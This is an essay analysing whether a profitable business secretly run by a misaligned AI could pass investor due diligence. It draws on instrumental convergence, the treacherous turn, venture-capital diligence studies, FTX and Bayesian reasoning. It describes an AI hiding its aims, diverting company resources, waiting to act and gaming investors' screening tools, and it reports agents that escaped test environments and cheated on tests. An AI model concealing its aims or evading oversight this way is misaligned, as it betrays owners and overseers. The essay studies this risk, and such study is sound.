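# Why a profitable AI-run business might pass investor scrutiny

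## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Investor scrutiny consists of due diligence, which is the investigation investors carry out before putting money into a company, and the monitoring that follows the investment. Investors mostly want to know whether the company is honest about its figures and whether its business will make money. One argument in AI safety holds that a company run by a misaligned AI could pass this scrutiny because it could be both honest about its figures and profitable. A misaligned AI is an AI system whose aims differ from those its developers, owners or users intend.

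Suppose a company sells scheduling software to dental clinics, and an AI system sets the prices, writes the code, answers the customers and decides what to build next. This is an AI-run business, meaning that an AI makes most of the operating decisions, whoever legally owns the firm. Several hundred clinics pay every month, and the accounts are clean. A human founder signs the papers, and the company is asking a venture fund for $10 million to expand. The AI also has a long-term aim unrelated to dentistry. Nobody at the fund asks about this aim, and it is hard to say which document in the file would have revealed it.

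The argument then runs:

1. An AI with almost any long-term aim has reason to gather resources.
2. A lawful, profitable company is one way to gather them.
3. Investors screen for fraud and for weak business models.
4. This company has neither fault.
5. So the screen does not stop it.

Premises 1 and 2 are about AI, premise 3 is about investors, and premise 4 describes the company. The conclusion doesn't follow unless premise 3 includes the word "only". Investors who also ask who is really in charge, or who keep the power to replace the management, might still stop the company.

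Evidence can bear on most of this. Researchers can test AI models for resource-seeking, observe whether AI systems can run a business at a profit, and read investors' checklists. But premise 4 is true of the dental company because the example stipulates it. Whether a real company with a hidden agenda (an aim that guides how the business is run and that its investors don't know about) could satisfy it is an open question. If not disclosing the agenda is itself fraud, premise 4 fails however good the accounts are.

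The argument is that a profitable business run by a misaligned AI might pass investor scrutiny, if such a business ever exists. It does not estimate how likely any particular AI is to be misaligned.

### Instrumental convergence

Premise 1 comes from the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will share some intermediate ones, because certain things help with nearly any goal. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, argues for this using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He starts by defining a system as intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so it has reason to resist. It would play less chess if its goal changed, so it has reason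 to protect its current goal. It could play more chess, and play it better, with more space, time, energy and matter, so it has reason to acquire them, and it has no built-in concern for whom it hurts in the process.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made this an explicit thesis. Many intelligent agents will probably pursue the same intermediate goals, because achieving them raises an agent's chance of reaching its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations. This can apply even when the final goal is modest. An AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, use more resources to keep checking that there are 32, as long as checking didn't interfere with its other goals.

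Bostrom disliked Omohundro's use of the word "drives" for these tendencies. People have no drive to file tax returns, but they file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with almost any project. The dental company's AI would file its taxes on time for much the same reason.

But his strongest conclusions concern a superintelligence without rivals. He notes that an agent with no easy way of acquiring resources may often find it not worth any effort to get more, and that the same may hold for an agent competing with others of similar power. An AI selling software to dentists is in that weaker position. Premise 1 still holds for the company because it is profitable, and a business that earns more than it costs is worth the effort of running. So premise 1 depends partly on premise 2.

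Philosophers have since gone after the thesis itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, pulls apart three claims that its defenders tend to run together:

- Certain things would help many agents reach their goals.
- Many agents will in fact pursue those things.
- Many agents will pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

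The step from each claim to the next needs its own argument. Thorstad observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

This objection weakens the company argument less than the takeover stories he has in mind. Running a scheduling business is much more like earning a salary than robbing a bank, and an AI with plenty of scruples could do it. Premises 1 and 2 need only the modest version of the thesis. But the conclusion matters because of what the AI does with the resources afterwards, and the objection applies fully there. Thorstad points out that an AI which set slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. Such an AI could raise its $10 million and pass every check, and do no harm beyond creating a surplus of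 tea.

He also doubts that advanced systems will be misaligned in the dramatic way the stories depend on, because language models understand moral reasons well. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave the right reasons. This is decent evidence that the model understands moral reasons, but much weaker evidence about its motives, since a system with a hidden agenda would give the same answer.

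Two other philosophers weaken premise 1 without rejecting it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal but suspects that it predicts little, because one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. He finds that it predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which the dental company's AI does not have. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that a rational agent whose desires are picked at random is still more likely to make certain choices, such as those that leave less to chance or keep its desires as they are. Monthly subscriptions from several hundred clinics do leave less to chance than a theft would, though this may not count for much.

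The existing experiments differ considerably from the case of an AI-run business. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats the thesis as conditional, holding for some systems under some conditions, and tests it in models trained by RLVR (reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check). The test has six subtasks based on the classic drives. A second model scores each answer between 0 and 1, and answers above 0.5 count towards an "Instrumental Rate". This measures what a model writes in reply to a prompt, not what it would do with a company bank account over three years. The writer Benjamin Todd recounts an incident that gives more direct evidence of conduct. He reports that AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI used secret message boards for months to find ways to escape their test environment, get internet access and cheat on the tests. They sought a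 resource because it helped with the task, as premise 1 predicts, but not by the lawful means described in premise 2.

### Why the lawful route

Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, the company in the argument doesn't break into other machines or steal. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) offer a reason for this difference in *How to Count AIs*, which proposes the A-corp, a legal entity that identified humans would own and AI systems would run. They expect A-corps to generally obey the law even if none of their AIs cares about lawfulness, because damages and confiscation would take resources that the AIs need for their own goals.

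Todd expects that even if developers train an AI to make money within the law, training will reward it for secretly breaking the law when that makes more money.

Both can be right about different systems. Investors' ordinary fraud checks will sometimes catch an AI that cuts corners. The argument concerns an AI far-sighted enough to see that a clean record is worth more to it than whatever it could steal this year. Premise 4 depends on how many misaligned systems would be that patient, which nobody knows.

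### The treacherous turn

Gathering money is harmless in itself. The worry comes from an idea in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that appears separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* (2014). Bostrom imagines researchers watching a young AI in a sealed test environment. The AI behaves better as it gets smarter, and people have already concluded from years of experience with cars and military robots that smarter AI is safer, so the researchers let it out. Bostrom argues that a weak AI with hostile aims also does best by cooperating. Once it is strong enough to gain by turning hostile, it does so without warning, which he calls the treacherous turn. Todd explains that an AI has no reason to try to escape while it is sure to be caught.

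A treacherous turn may come from an AI's deliberate plan to behave well while it builds strength, but it may also happen without a plan. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only in ordinary ways, so it gives helpful answers, shows a delightful personality and makes money. Later it becomes capable enough to work out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happy more reliably.

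The sponsor story is more awkward for investors. On the day of the $10 million round, the AI in that story has hidden nothing. If someone asked about its aims, it could truthfully say that it wanted to make its backers happy.

The five-step argument combines these published ideas and adds the investors. Arbel and colleagues come close to it when they answer the objection that A-corps would hasten a treacherous turn by giving AIs resources they could not otherwise easily acquire. They reply that A-corps would gather resources where the legal system could monitor and confiscate them. They add that a steady lawful income would make going rogue less attractive, and that other A-corps, which profit from trade and order, would have their own reasons to resist one that turned.

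The reply that the company's assets could be confiscated works only if somebody has grounds to confiscate them, and a court has none if the company has committed no visible offence. The point about income seems stronger, at least for an AI that can satisfy its aims bit by bit with money it is allowed to spend. Even then, as the same article concedes, a human owner would not naturally want the firm's assets spent on the AI's private projects, and might take everything out as dividends and wind the company up.

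### How a company raises the money

A private company usually raises money in rounds, selling new shares each time. In the seed round, wealthy individuals and small funds invest anywhere from a few hundred thousand dollars to a few million. The company has little history to check, so they mostly judge the founder and the product. A venture capital firm typically leads the next round, the Series A, for which $10 million is an ordinary size. The firm's partners study the market and call customers, while its lawyers review the contracts and the share register. Later rounds (Series B, C and so on) bring in larger funds, which commonly want externally audited accounts. If the company lists its shares on a stock exchange, investment banks and their lawyers investigate it before selling the shares to the public, auditors sign off several years of accounts, and a regulator reviews the prospectus.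 In the United States, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission check whether the disclosure is adequate, but they do not judge whether the company is a good investment. The AI therefore has to satisfy several groups of people over perhaps ten years, although each group is somewhat reassured that the previous one invested.

### Who the founder is, and what the AI is doing

All of those people deal with the human founder, and the dental company could have any of three.

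- The knowing founder is aware of the AI's agenda and keeps quiet about it. There is then a person who lies when investors ask, and who might confess or fall out with a colleague.
- The unknowing founder runs the company in good faith, could overrule the AI, and sees no reason to. This founder answers every question honestly and wrongly.
- The front has no real say. The AI, or somebody behind it, makes the decisions and the founder lends a name and a signature, whether or not anyone has explained what for.

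A founder who doesn't know how the AI makes its decisions is in an ordinary position. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says that he already trusts other people with decisions whose workings he couldn't explain, and that he doesn't think this is bad in itself. A founder whose AI has been right about pricing for three years will probably stop asking how it sets the prices.

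What the AI does with the company matters as much as who fronts it. The AI may be diverting resources now, using the firm's money or computing capacity for a purpose its owners did not authorise. If the company spends $4 million of the new money on computing and the AI uses a tenth of that for something unrelated to dentists, then $400,000 has in a sense gone missing, even though every invoice is real. Diversion immediately weakens premise 4 because it wrongs the owners and gives an auditor something to find.

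Or the AI may reinvest the profits in growth. When two expansions look about equally good, it picks the one that will later serve its own aim, such as a data centre rather than a sales office. Investors in young companies usually want growth anyway, so for years their interests and the AI's align. The AI's aim does shape its decisions, but each one also has a respectable business reason.

An AI that is waiting makes every decision an honest manager would make until the situation changes and it gains more by doing something else. Until then, even the most thorough search of the company's records would find only a well-run software business.

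## What investors check before they put money in

A venture fund considering a $10 million investment in the dental company would take a few months to decide and spend perhaps a hundred hours investigating. *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account of this process, based on a survey of 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms between November 2015 and March 2016. Its figures may flatter the industry, because the investors were describing their own work and the sample leans towards successful firms. The figures are also ten years old, and investors' checks seem to have become less strict since.

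### From introduction to signature

Funds mostly find companies through people they know. In the survey, professional contacts supplied 31% of deals, other investors 20%, and companies already in the fund's portfolio 8%. Funds found another 28% through their own searches, and only 10% came from managers who approached the fund. So the dental company's founder would do well to get an introduction, which is already a mild check because somebody has to be willing to make it.

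If the company looks promising, someone from the fund meets its managers. If that goes well, the other partners review the company and then start full due diligence. They call references, study the industry and compare the company with its peers. A company that passes receives a term sheet, a short and mostly non-binding document stating how much the fund will invest and what rights it wants in return. Lawyers then draft the contracts, both sides sign, and the fund sends the money.

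The timing of these checks varies. In *Due Diligence Dilemma*, Aran and Packin (2025) place the most thorough checks after the term sheet. The lead investor then sends a list of requests, the company uploads its documents to a shared online "data room", and outside professionals often do the checking. Some funds offer a term sheet before any formal diligence to secure the deal ahead of rivals.

For each deal it closed, the average firm in the survey considered 101 companies, met the managers of 28, discussed 10 among the partners, carried out due diligence on 4.8 and offered 1.7 term sheets. Investors therefore turn away about 96 of every 101 companies before formal due diligence, based on a pitch, a view of the market and perhaps a meeting or two. A company with several hundred paying clinics would have a better chance than most of getting through this early screening.

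The average deal took 83 days to close, with 118 hours of due diligence and ten reference calls. Early-stage firms spent 81 hours on due diligence and late-stage firms spent 184. Investors specializing in information technology, the most likely buyers of shares in a scheduling company, spent 76 hours and closed in 59 days.

The management team was an important factor for 95% of investment firms and the most important one for 47%. Fewer firms counted the business model (83%), the product (74%) or the market (68%) as important. The firms cared more about people than about fraud or weak business models, which seems to conflict with premise 3, which says investors screen for those two things. But the quality they most often wanted in a team was ability, followed by industry experience, passion, entrepreneurial experience and teamwork. Honesty is not among the five, though investors may take it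 for granted. A company whose AI makes consistently good decisions will look as if it has a very able team.

Some of this evaluation is informal, despite the hours firms spend on it. Of the firms surveyed, 44% often made investment decisions by gut feeling, 20% did not forecast a company's cash flows, and 9% used no financial measure.

### What each check can find

In *Due Diligence and the Allocation of Venture Capital*, Fu and Taylor (2024) write that the goals of due diligence are to assess a start-up's potential and to verify its claims. Neither may reveal an AI's hidden agenda. If nobody has asked about the AI's aims, the company has made no claim about them for investors to verify, and if the AI runs the business well, its aims do not reduce the start-up's potential.

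The table lists the main checks. The last column is a judgement because nobody has tried these checks on a company known to have such an agenda.

| Check | Question it answers | Would a hidden agenda change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Did the company earn and spend what it reports? | Only if the AI is diverting money and the payments look odd |
| Customer calls | Do customers use the product, and do they plan to stay? | No |
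| Founder references | Is the founder capable, honest and good to work with? | Perhaps, if the founder knows of the agenda or is a front |
| Background checks | Does the founder have convictions, lawsuits or a false CV? | Rarely, and the AI has no such record to search |
| Technology | Does the product work, and will it cope with more customers? | Seldom, because reviewers test the product and not the reasons for building it |
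| Legal title | Does the company own its code, and who owns the company? | Only if there is a secret owner or the AI has moved assets elsewhere |

Early-stage investors make one check that directly concerns motive. According to Aran and Packin, the investors' lawyers look at whether employment terms and shareholdings give the founders and key employees the same incentives as the other shareholders. For example, founders commonly earn their shares over several years, so they lose money if they leave early or wreck the company.

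This works because founders want to be rich, or at least not poor. The dental company's AI gets no shares. Shares would give it a reason to make the company valuable, which it already has, but no new reason to care what happens to the money afterwards.

### References for a founder, and for an AI

Founder references come closest to testing motive. The company supplies some of the names, and a careful investor also calls people who aren't on the list, such as former colleagues. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues, 2026) describes investors as assessing founders' capabilities, integrity and fit. An investor might ask whether the person would work with the founder again, how the founder behaved when money ran short, and whether bad news reached the board promptly. Investors use the answers to predict how the founder will behave, because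 people's characters are fairly stable and a founder who was honest with investors in the last crisis will probably be honest in the next one.

When an AI makes the decisions, checking the founder's references helps investors predict the behavior of the wrong decision-maker. An unknowing founder gets excellent references and deserves them. A knowing founder may have deceived people before, and a former colleague may remember it, but there is nothing to remember if this is the founder's first lie. Reference checks are more likely to raise doubts about a front, because an old boss may be astonished to hear that this person now runs a fast-growing software company.

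An investor could ask for references on the AI, as they might for a founder. Thousands of other businesses may use the same model, and its developer will have tested it, so there could be far more experience to draw on than with any founder. But the same model can behave differently with other instructions and tools, and a new version may replace it next year, leaving the investor with references for a system that no longer runs the company. An AI planning a treacherous turn, in which it behaves well until it can succeed in acting against people, would also have good references.

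Investors may learn more by asking the founder when they last overruled the AI and what happened. A founder with no real say would struggle to answer convincingly. If they don't realize they lack control, they might honestly answer that they have never needed to overrule it, which should worry the investor a little.

### What later investors, auditors and stock exchanges add

Aran and Packin write that investors check much more in later rounds, when they review financial statements, debts, profit margins, projections, possible lawsuits, employment agreements and the main contracts with customers and suppliers. In the Gompers survey, late-stage firms called 13 references on average, compared with eight for early-stage firms.

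The team was the most important factor for 53% of early-stage investment firms but only 39% of late-stage ones, which put more weight on the business model and the price. As the dental company grows, its investors look harder at everything, but who runs it matters less to them relative to how well the business does.

An auditor checks whether the accounts give a fair picture, looking for misstatements large enough to affect a reader's decisions. Auditors typically confirm balances with the bank, match a sample of invoices to contracts and payments, and ask about dealings with people connected to the company. If the dental company's AI had diverted $400,000 of computing, the auditor could confirm that the cloud provider sent the bills and that the company paid them. The sum would probably be large enough to matter for a company that size, but somebody would first have to recognise it as a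 loss, and the invoices do not show what the machines were computing.

A stock-exchange listing brings in people with more to lose from a careless check. In the United States, the investment banks that sell the shares can be liable for false statements in the offering documents unless they can show that they investigated reasonably. The prospectus must also name the large shareholders and describe the management, so a person fronting for an AI has to deceive more people and sign more documents. This is a real obstacle for a company that lies, but for an honest-looking founder with true accounts, it is mostly a slow and expensive repetition of earlier checks.

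### Faster checks, and more software

Aran and Packin call the practices in the Gompers survey "anachronistic" for the 2020s. During the boom at the start of the decade, funds competed so intensely that many investors reduced or dropped reference calls and increasingly skipped background checks. Tiger Global, a hedge fund that moved heavily into start-ups, sometimes finished its due diligence in a few days. The share of venture deals that required a formal opinion from lawyers fell from about three-quarters to about half within three years.

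Fu and Taylor measured part of this without relying on investors' own accounts. They used anonymous mobile phone location data to identify devices that probably belonged to employees of venture firms and start-ups, then counted the hours that one group spent at the other's offices in the 18 months before an investment. The data cover about 22,000 American deals from 2018 to 2023. Investors spent less time with companies when the market was hot and when the investors were busy. Doubling the number of rival investors meeting the same start-up was associated with 13% fewer hours, and doubling the investor's recent deals per employee was associated with 22% fewer. The method misses phone calls and video meetings, so the totals are too low, and the figures are correlations. Still, they suggest that a very attractive company gets less scrutiny because it is attractive, which would help a misaligned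 AI with a good product.

The rush to invest seems to have eased. Walker (2025) looked at more than 2,000 American funds that use Carta's software in *VCs Are Spending More Time on Diligence Not Less*. Funds that started in 2020 and 2021 had invested 60% of their money within two years, compared with the usual 40% or so, and more recent funds have been slower. But a fund can take longer to invest its money without checking any company more carefully.

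Some investors now use AI to do the checking. Visible (2026), a software vendor, reports that 57% of the investment firms it surveyed use AI regularly or have made it core to their work. Tech.eu's *Inside Startup Due Dil* (2026) describes a tool, built by a partner at a venture firm, that uses ten AI agents to verify founders' claims and look for risks in ten minutes instead of hours.

The most detailed account comes from Hellmann and colleagues, who conducted 30 interviews in 2025 with people at venture firms that use AI heavily. At one firm, software screens about a thousand companies a week and forwards a few dozen. In due diligence, AI tools calculate customer retention from transaction files, compare the company's claims with outside sources, extract clauses from contracts, and link founders to past companies and news reports that might point to fraud. People still make nearly all the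 final decisions, and they want to see in person how founders handle uncomfortable questions. Several firms tried personality tests but dropped them because the results were too noisy.

These tools should make diversion harder. Software can check every invoice, while an overworked associate reads twenty, and it may detect that computing costs are rising faster than the number of clinics. An AI that only makes sensible business decisions leaves no such discrepancy to detect. Such an AI may also be good at getting through the first filter. Hellmann and colleagues heard that some founders already adjust their websites and profiles to suit investors' AI systems, and an AI that writes its own company's website could do the same.

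Robbins (2026) reports in *VCs backed the AI boom. Now founders are burying them in slop* that venture capitalists have begun to judge founders by how they use AI in emails and pitch decks. This tests how founders present themselves and doesn't examine the AI's aims. But it could lead to more useful checks, since an investor who wonders whether AI wrote an email might also wonder whether AI set the company's prices.

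### Proxy due diligence and FTX

Many investors rely partly on one another. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley used the term "proxy due diligence" for treating a well-known investor's presence in a company as a substitute for checking the company. Suppose a famous fund leads the dental company's Series A after a hurried two-week review. The next fund sees the famous name and assumes that somebody has done the work, and the fund after that has two investors' names to reassure it.

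Aran and Packin explain why checking less can be sensible for each fund but bad for everyone together. About 6% of venture investments typically produce 60% or more of the returns. A fund that misses one of these rare successes may forgo many times what it would lose by putting the same money into a fraud. Founders of sought-after companies can also choose their investors, and they tend to prefer ones who move fast and don't press them about finances and governance. Each fund therefore has reason to check less and hope that the others have checked more.

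Hellmann and colleagues found a fund that has automated its reliance on earlier investors. It ignores information about founders, which it considers too noisy, and looks instead at the track records of the company's earlier investors. It has no investment committee, invests when several AI models agree, and never leads a round. If the earlier investors missed something about who was running the company, the fund has no separate way to find out.

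FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, is the best-known case of investors checking too little. It had raised more than $2 billion from many prominent investors. The venture firm Sequoia Capital put in $214 million after what it called a rigorous process. Tiger Global hired the consultancy Bain & Company to do due diligence before investing $38 million.

*Tech venture capital fueled FTX's rise* (Carpenter, 2022) describes problems that investors in FTX could have found. The founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had shown them messy and incomplete spreadsheets instead of audited accounts. The board consisted of Bankman-Fried, a former FTX executive and a lawyer in Antigua, and included no one from the funds that had invested. The company had lent billions of dollars of its customers' money to Alameda Research, a trading firm he had also founded. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried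 of fraud in 2023.

FTX supports the company argument less than it seems to. Premise 4 was false of FTX, because its books were a mess and it was misusing customers' money, so asking for audited accounts might have been enough to stop it. The dental company could provide its audited accounts the same afternoon an investor asked for them. FTX does show that a long list of famous investors is poor evidence that anyone has looked closely, even at the things all investors agree they should check.

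### The weak duty to investigate

Aran and Packin find that the law does rather little to make venture funds more careful. A fund's managers (its general partners) owe a duty of care to its investors (its limited partners), such as pension funds and university endowments. But Delaware law, which governs most American funds, allows the partnership agreement to reduce or remove this duty. Agreements typically excuse mistakes made in good faith, so in practice managers are liable only for something like gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. Funds also rarely promise to carry out any particular check, so investors seldom have a broken promise to sue over.

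Limited partners accept this because one bad investment hardly hurts them. Sequoia told its limited partners that a $150 million loss on FTX was offset by about $7.5 billion of gains in the same fund, some of them unrealized.

Outsiders, such as customers and employees, have an even harder time holding a fund responsible for helping a fraud. They generally have to prove that the fund actually knew of the wrongdoing and substantially helped it. Showing that a competent investigation would have found it isn't enough. FTX customers have sued Sequoia and two other investors over their public praise for the company, and the case was undecided when Aran and Packin wrote. The Securities and Exchange Commission asked FTX's investors whether they had due diligence procedures and had followed them, and later made such procedures one of its priorities for inspecting fund managers in 2024.

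So a fund that never asked who makes the decisions at the dental company would probably have broken no duty. Aran and Packin would like to raise that standard without rigid rules. In *When Venture Capital’s Speed Runs Ahead of Its Due Diligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they suggest official but non-binding guidance on what reasonable due diligence involves, perhaps with a code that the industry helps to write. Neither proposal is about misaligned AI, but it would be easy to add a question about it to such a code.

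### How much fraud nobody finds

Auditors, regulators, journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) watch large listed companies. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimate in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* that about two-thirds of frauds at these companies still go undetected.

Undetected misconduct is hard to count, so Dyck and colleagues studied companies that came under extra scrutiny after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed. The firm had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies before the 2001 scandal at its client Enron brought it down. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine them closely, as did journalists and short sellers. The researchers counted only misconduct that began before this extra scrutiny, so the scrutiny could not have deterred it.

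The calculation assumes that fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies, which earlier research supports. If, for example, frauds came to light at 3% of former Andersen clients and 1% of other companies, ordinary scrutiny catches at most a third of frauds, because even the extra scrutiny of former Andersen clients will have missed some.

Their best estimate from the real data is that about a third of frauds are detected, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. They divide the rate of detected fraud by that share and conclude that about 10% of large listed companies were committing securities fraud in an average year. The cases are allegations that companies settled out of court, so nobody proved intent, and the data end in 2005. The data don't cover start-ups, though it would be surprising if private companies with fewer people watching them did much better.

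This evidence concerns deception that trained people were looking for and had the power to uncover. Dyck and colleagues counted misrepresentation, so their undetected two-thirds does not include a company with true accounts and an AI whose aims nobody has asked about. But if professionals miss most false statements in published accounts, they are unlikely to do better with an aim that appears in no accounts.

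### Stricter investors

A company that needs money for ten years has to get past some careful investors. Carpenter cites a report that Andreessen Horowitz, another leading venture firm, turned FTX down partly because its partners did not trust Bankman-Fried. Commentators quoted by Aran and Packin say that experienced investors saw warning signs at Theranos, the blood-testing company, which then raised most of its money from people outside the technology industry.

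Both companies raised the money anyway, because a company needs only enough investors to say yes. Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, studied more than 8,000 companies that came to one early-stage fund. About 30% of them raised at least $1 million in venture capital, though the fund backed only about a hundred (Kaplan, *For Startups, the First $1 Million Is the Easy Part*, Chicago Booth). A founder refused by one strict fund loses some time but may still raise money from others.

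Of the companies the fund backed, only 32% went on to raise more than $10 million, and 13% more than $25 million. Jang and Kaplan also find that companies the fund did more diligence on performed better afterwards, so careful checking does seem to pick out good businesses. Team quality helped predict which companies got their first money, while the market and the product better explained which ones succeeded in the long run.

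How much later investors' scrutiny helps depends on what is wrong with the company. Years of audits and increasingly suspicious lawyers make it harder for the company to keep funding an AI's private project or relying on a founder who can't explain its decisions. The scrutiny is less of a risk to an AI that is reinvesting profits or waiting, because later investors are stricter mostly about revenue, contracts and growth, and the AI has had several more years to get those right.

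## Why a good business tells investors little about its aims

A company that satisfies strict later investors is very probably a good business. Whether its AI wants what its owners want is a separate question, and good results have little bearing on it. The reason comes from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. In its odds form the rule is a single multiplication:

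odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose an investor thinks the odds are 1 to 9 that a company has invented its customers. The investor phones ten of the listed customers, and all ten describe the product. If this would happen with 95% of honest companies and 5% of fraudulent ones, the likelihood ratio for fraud is 5/95, or 1/19, and the odds of fraud drop to 1 to 171. Phone calls are a good test for fraud because honest companies are much more likely to pass than fraudulent ones.

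Two other hypotheses about the dental company are that its AI wants what the owners want, and that it has a hidden agenda but is running the company well in the meantime. The clinics would pick up the phone in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The same is true of clean accounts, low customer turnover and anything else a competent manager would produce regardless of its long-term aims. Collecting more evidence of this kind doesn't help, because the combined likelihood ratio is still 1.

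### A thousand applicants

The figures in this example are invented. A thousand companies apply for money, and investors carry out due diligence on all of them.

| Type of company | Applicants | Pass rate | Funded | Share of applicants | Share of funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 100 | 10% | 10 | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Weak business | 600 | 15% | 90 | 60.0% | 32.1% |
| Sound and honest | 290 | 60% | 174 | 29.0% | 62.1% |
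| Sound with a hidden agenda | 10 | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Total | 1,000 | | 280 | | |

Due diligence works well here, cutting the share of frauds by almost two-thirds and the share of weak businesses by almost half. But the share of companies with a hidden agenda roughly doubles, from 1.0% to 2.1%. The process doesn't favour them over other sound businesses. The share of all sound businesses rises when investors turn the rest away.

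Among the sound companies, due diligence doesn't change the share with a hidden agenda. Ten of the 300 sound applicants had one, as did six of the 180 that got money, which is 3.3% in both groups.

Real funds are far pickier, but this doesn't affect the argument. The last column depends only on the ratios between the four pass rates, so dividing them all by the same number doesn't change it.

Further rounds of checking also have little effect on the share of companies with a hidden agenda. If the 280 funded companies go through a second round with the same pass rates, that share rises to 2.9%, and a third round takes it to 3.2%. The limit is 3.3%, which investors would reach if they removed every fraud and every weak business. So a company that has passed several rounds is slightly more likely to have a hidden agenda than an average applicant, because it is much more likely to be a sound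 business.

### What a test would be worth to an investor

Suppose the investor puts $1 million into each of the 280 companies, and six of them have hidden agendas that, left alone, would each cost the investor the entire stake in that company. A perfect test for hidden agendas would then be worth 6/280 of $1 million, or about $21,400 per company.

This is worth something, but the investor has better things to pay for. If weak businesses also lose the whole stake, a perfect test for weakness would be worth 90/280 of $1 million, or about $321,000. An investor with a hundred spare hours would do better to check whether dentists will still want the software in five years.

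The $21,400 is also a high estimate. A venture fund usually has about ten years to return its investors' money, and a patient AI might wait longer than that to act on its agenda. If the AI acts only after the fund has sold its shares, the fund makes the same profit as it would on an honest company, so the test is worth nothing to the fund. If there is a one-in-four chance that the AI acts while the fund still holds the shares, the test is worth about $5,400.

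Real tests are also sometimes wrong. A test might catch half of the hidden agendas but wrongly reject 5% of the sound and honest companies. Across the 280 companies, it would save three stakes totaling $3 million and turn away about nine good investments. If each of those would have earned a profit of $500,000, the investor would give up more than $4 million and be better off without the test.

If the next buyer of the shares is going to test the company, the current investor can't count on selling before trouble starts, and so has a reason to test it now. But the next buyer has the same incentives and will probably skip the test too.

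The calculation also leaves out harm to people who don't own shares. If each company with a hidden agenda eventually does $1 billion of damage to other people, the expected damage is about $21.4 million per funded company, but the test is still worth $21,400 to the investor. Large pension funds, which own a little of almost everything, would bear some of that damage, but they leave the checking to the venture funds.

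### Pooling

When different types look the same from outside, economists call it pooling. In a 1973 paper on job markets, Michael Spence asked when an employer could infer ability from a diploma, even if the education taught nothing useful. In his simplest example, less able workers produce 1 unit and able workers produce 2. An amount of education *y* costs a less able worker *y* and an able worker only *y*/2, because studying is easier for able workers. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold and 1 to everyone else.

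Reaching the threshold raises a worker's pay by 1. If the threshold is above 1, a less able worker won't try to reach it, because the education would cost more than the raise. An able worker, for whom education costs less, will reach it as long as it is below 2. With any threshold between 1 and 2, only the able workers get the diploma, so employers can tell the two groups apart. If education cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice, which is called pooling, and employers would learn nothing from a diploma.

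Investors can use profit to tell sound companies from weak ones, because weak companies can't easily earn it. But a hidden agenda doesn't make it harder for an AI to sell scheduling software, at least while the AI is reinvesting or waiting. AIs with and without such an agenda both have good reason to earn a profit, and one can earn it as easily as the other. By Spence's reasoning, seeing the profit shouldn't change investors' beliefs about the AI's aims.

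### Checking an AI against what is already known

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a related problem, in which someone takes advice from an AI that may be misaligned and that person can check the advice only against established data. The main example is medical. Suppose a doctor knows that a risky treatment works for 40% of patients but not which ones. The AI sees one more fact about each patient, which happens to divide them into groups of 40% and 60%. The AI then reports how this fact relates to the need for treatment. The doctor scores 1 for each patient treated correctly, loses 1 for each treated needlessly, and scores 0 for the rest.

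Suppose the smaller group is exactly the patients who need the treatment. An aligned AI reports this, and the doctor scores an average of 0.4 per patient. A misaligned AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report agrees with everything the doctor knows. The doctor treats the whole larger group, helps nobody, and scores −0.6. The doctor would have scored 0 by ignoring the AI and treating no one.

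Investors who compare a company's claims with its bank statements do much the same as this doctor, and they will catch any claim that contradicts the records. They may be worse off than the doctor, because the AI in the model has to lie to do harm, and someone who followed up the patients would find out. The dental company's AI may not have said anything false. But the model is too pessimistic for this comparison in one respect, since its misaligned AI wants the exact opposite of what the doctor wants, while a hidden agenda may merely differ from the owners' aims.

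Fudenberg and Liang limit how much a misaligned AI can affect, rather than trying to detect it. If 25% of patients need treatment and the extra fact picks out only 1% of them, a misaligned AI can cause needless treatment for at most that 1%. It can't make a case for treating the other 99%, because at most about a quarter of them could need it. The protection is weaker when the share of patients who need treatment is closer to half. If half need it, the AI can put all of them in the larger group and get the doctor to treat 99% of the population. Limiting the AI also reduces how much good an aligned AI can do.

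Venture funds already limit their losses by putting a small part of their money into each company, but this doesn't limit the harm a company can do to anyone else.

### The assumption of equal pass rates

The result depends on the two 60% figures in the table being equal, but there are reasons to think either could be higher than the other.

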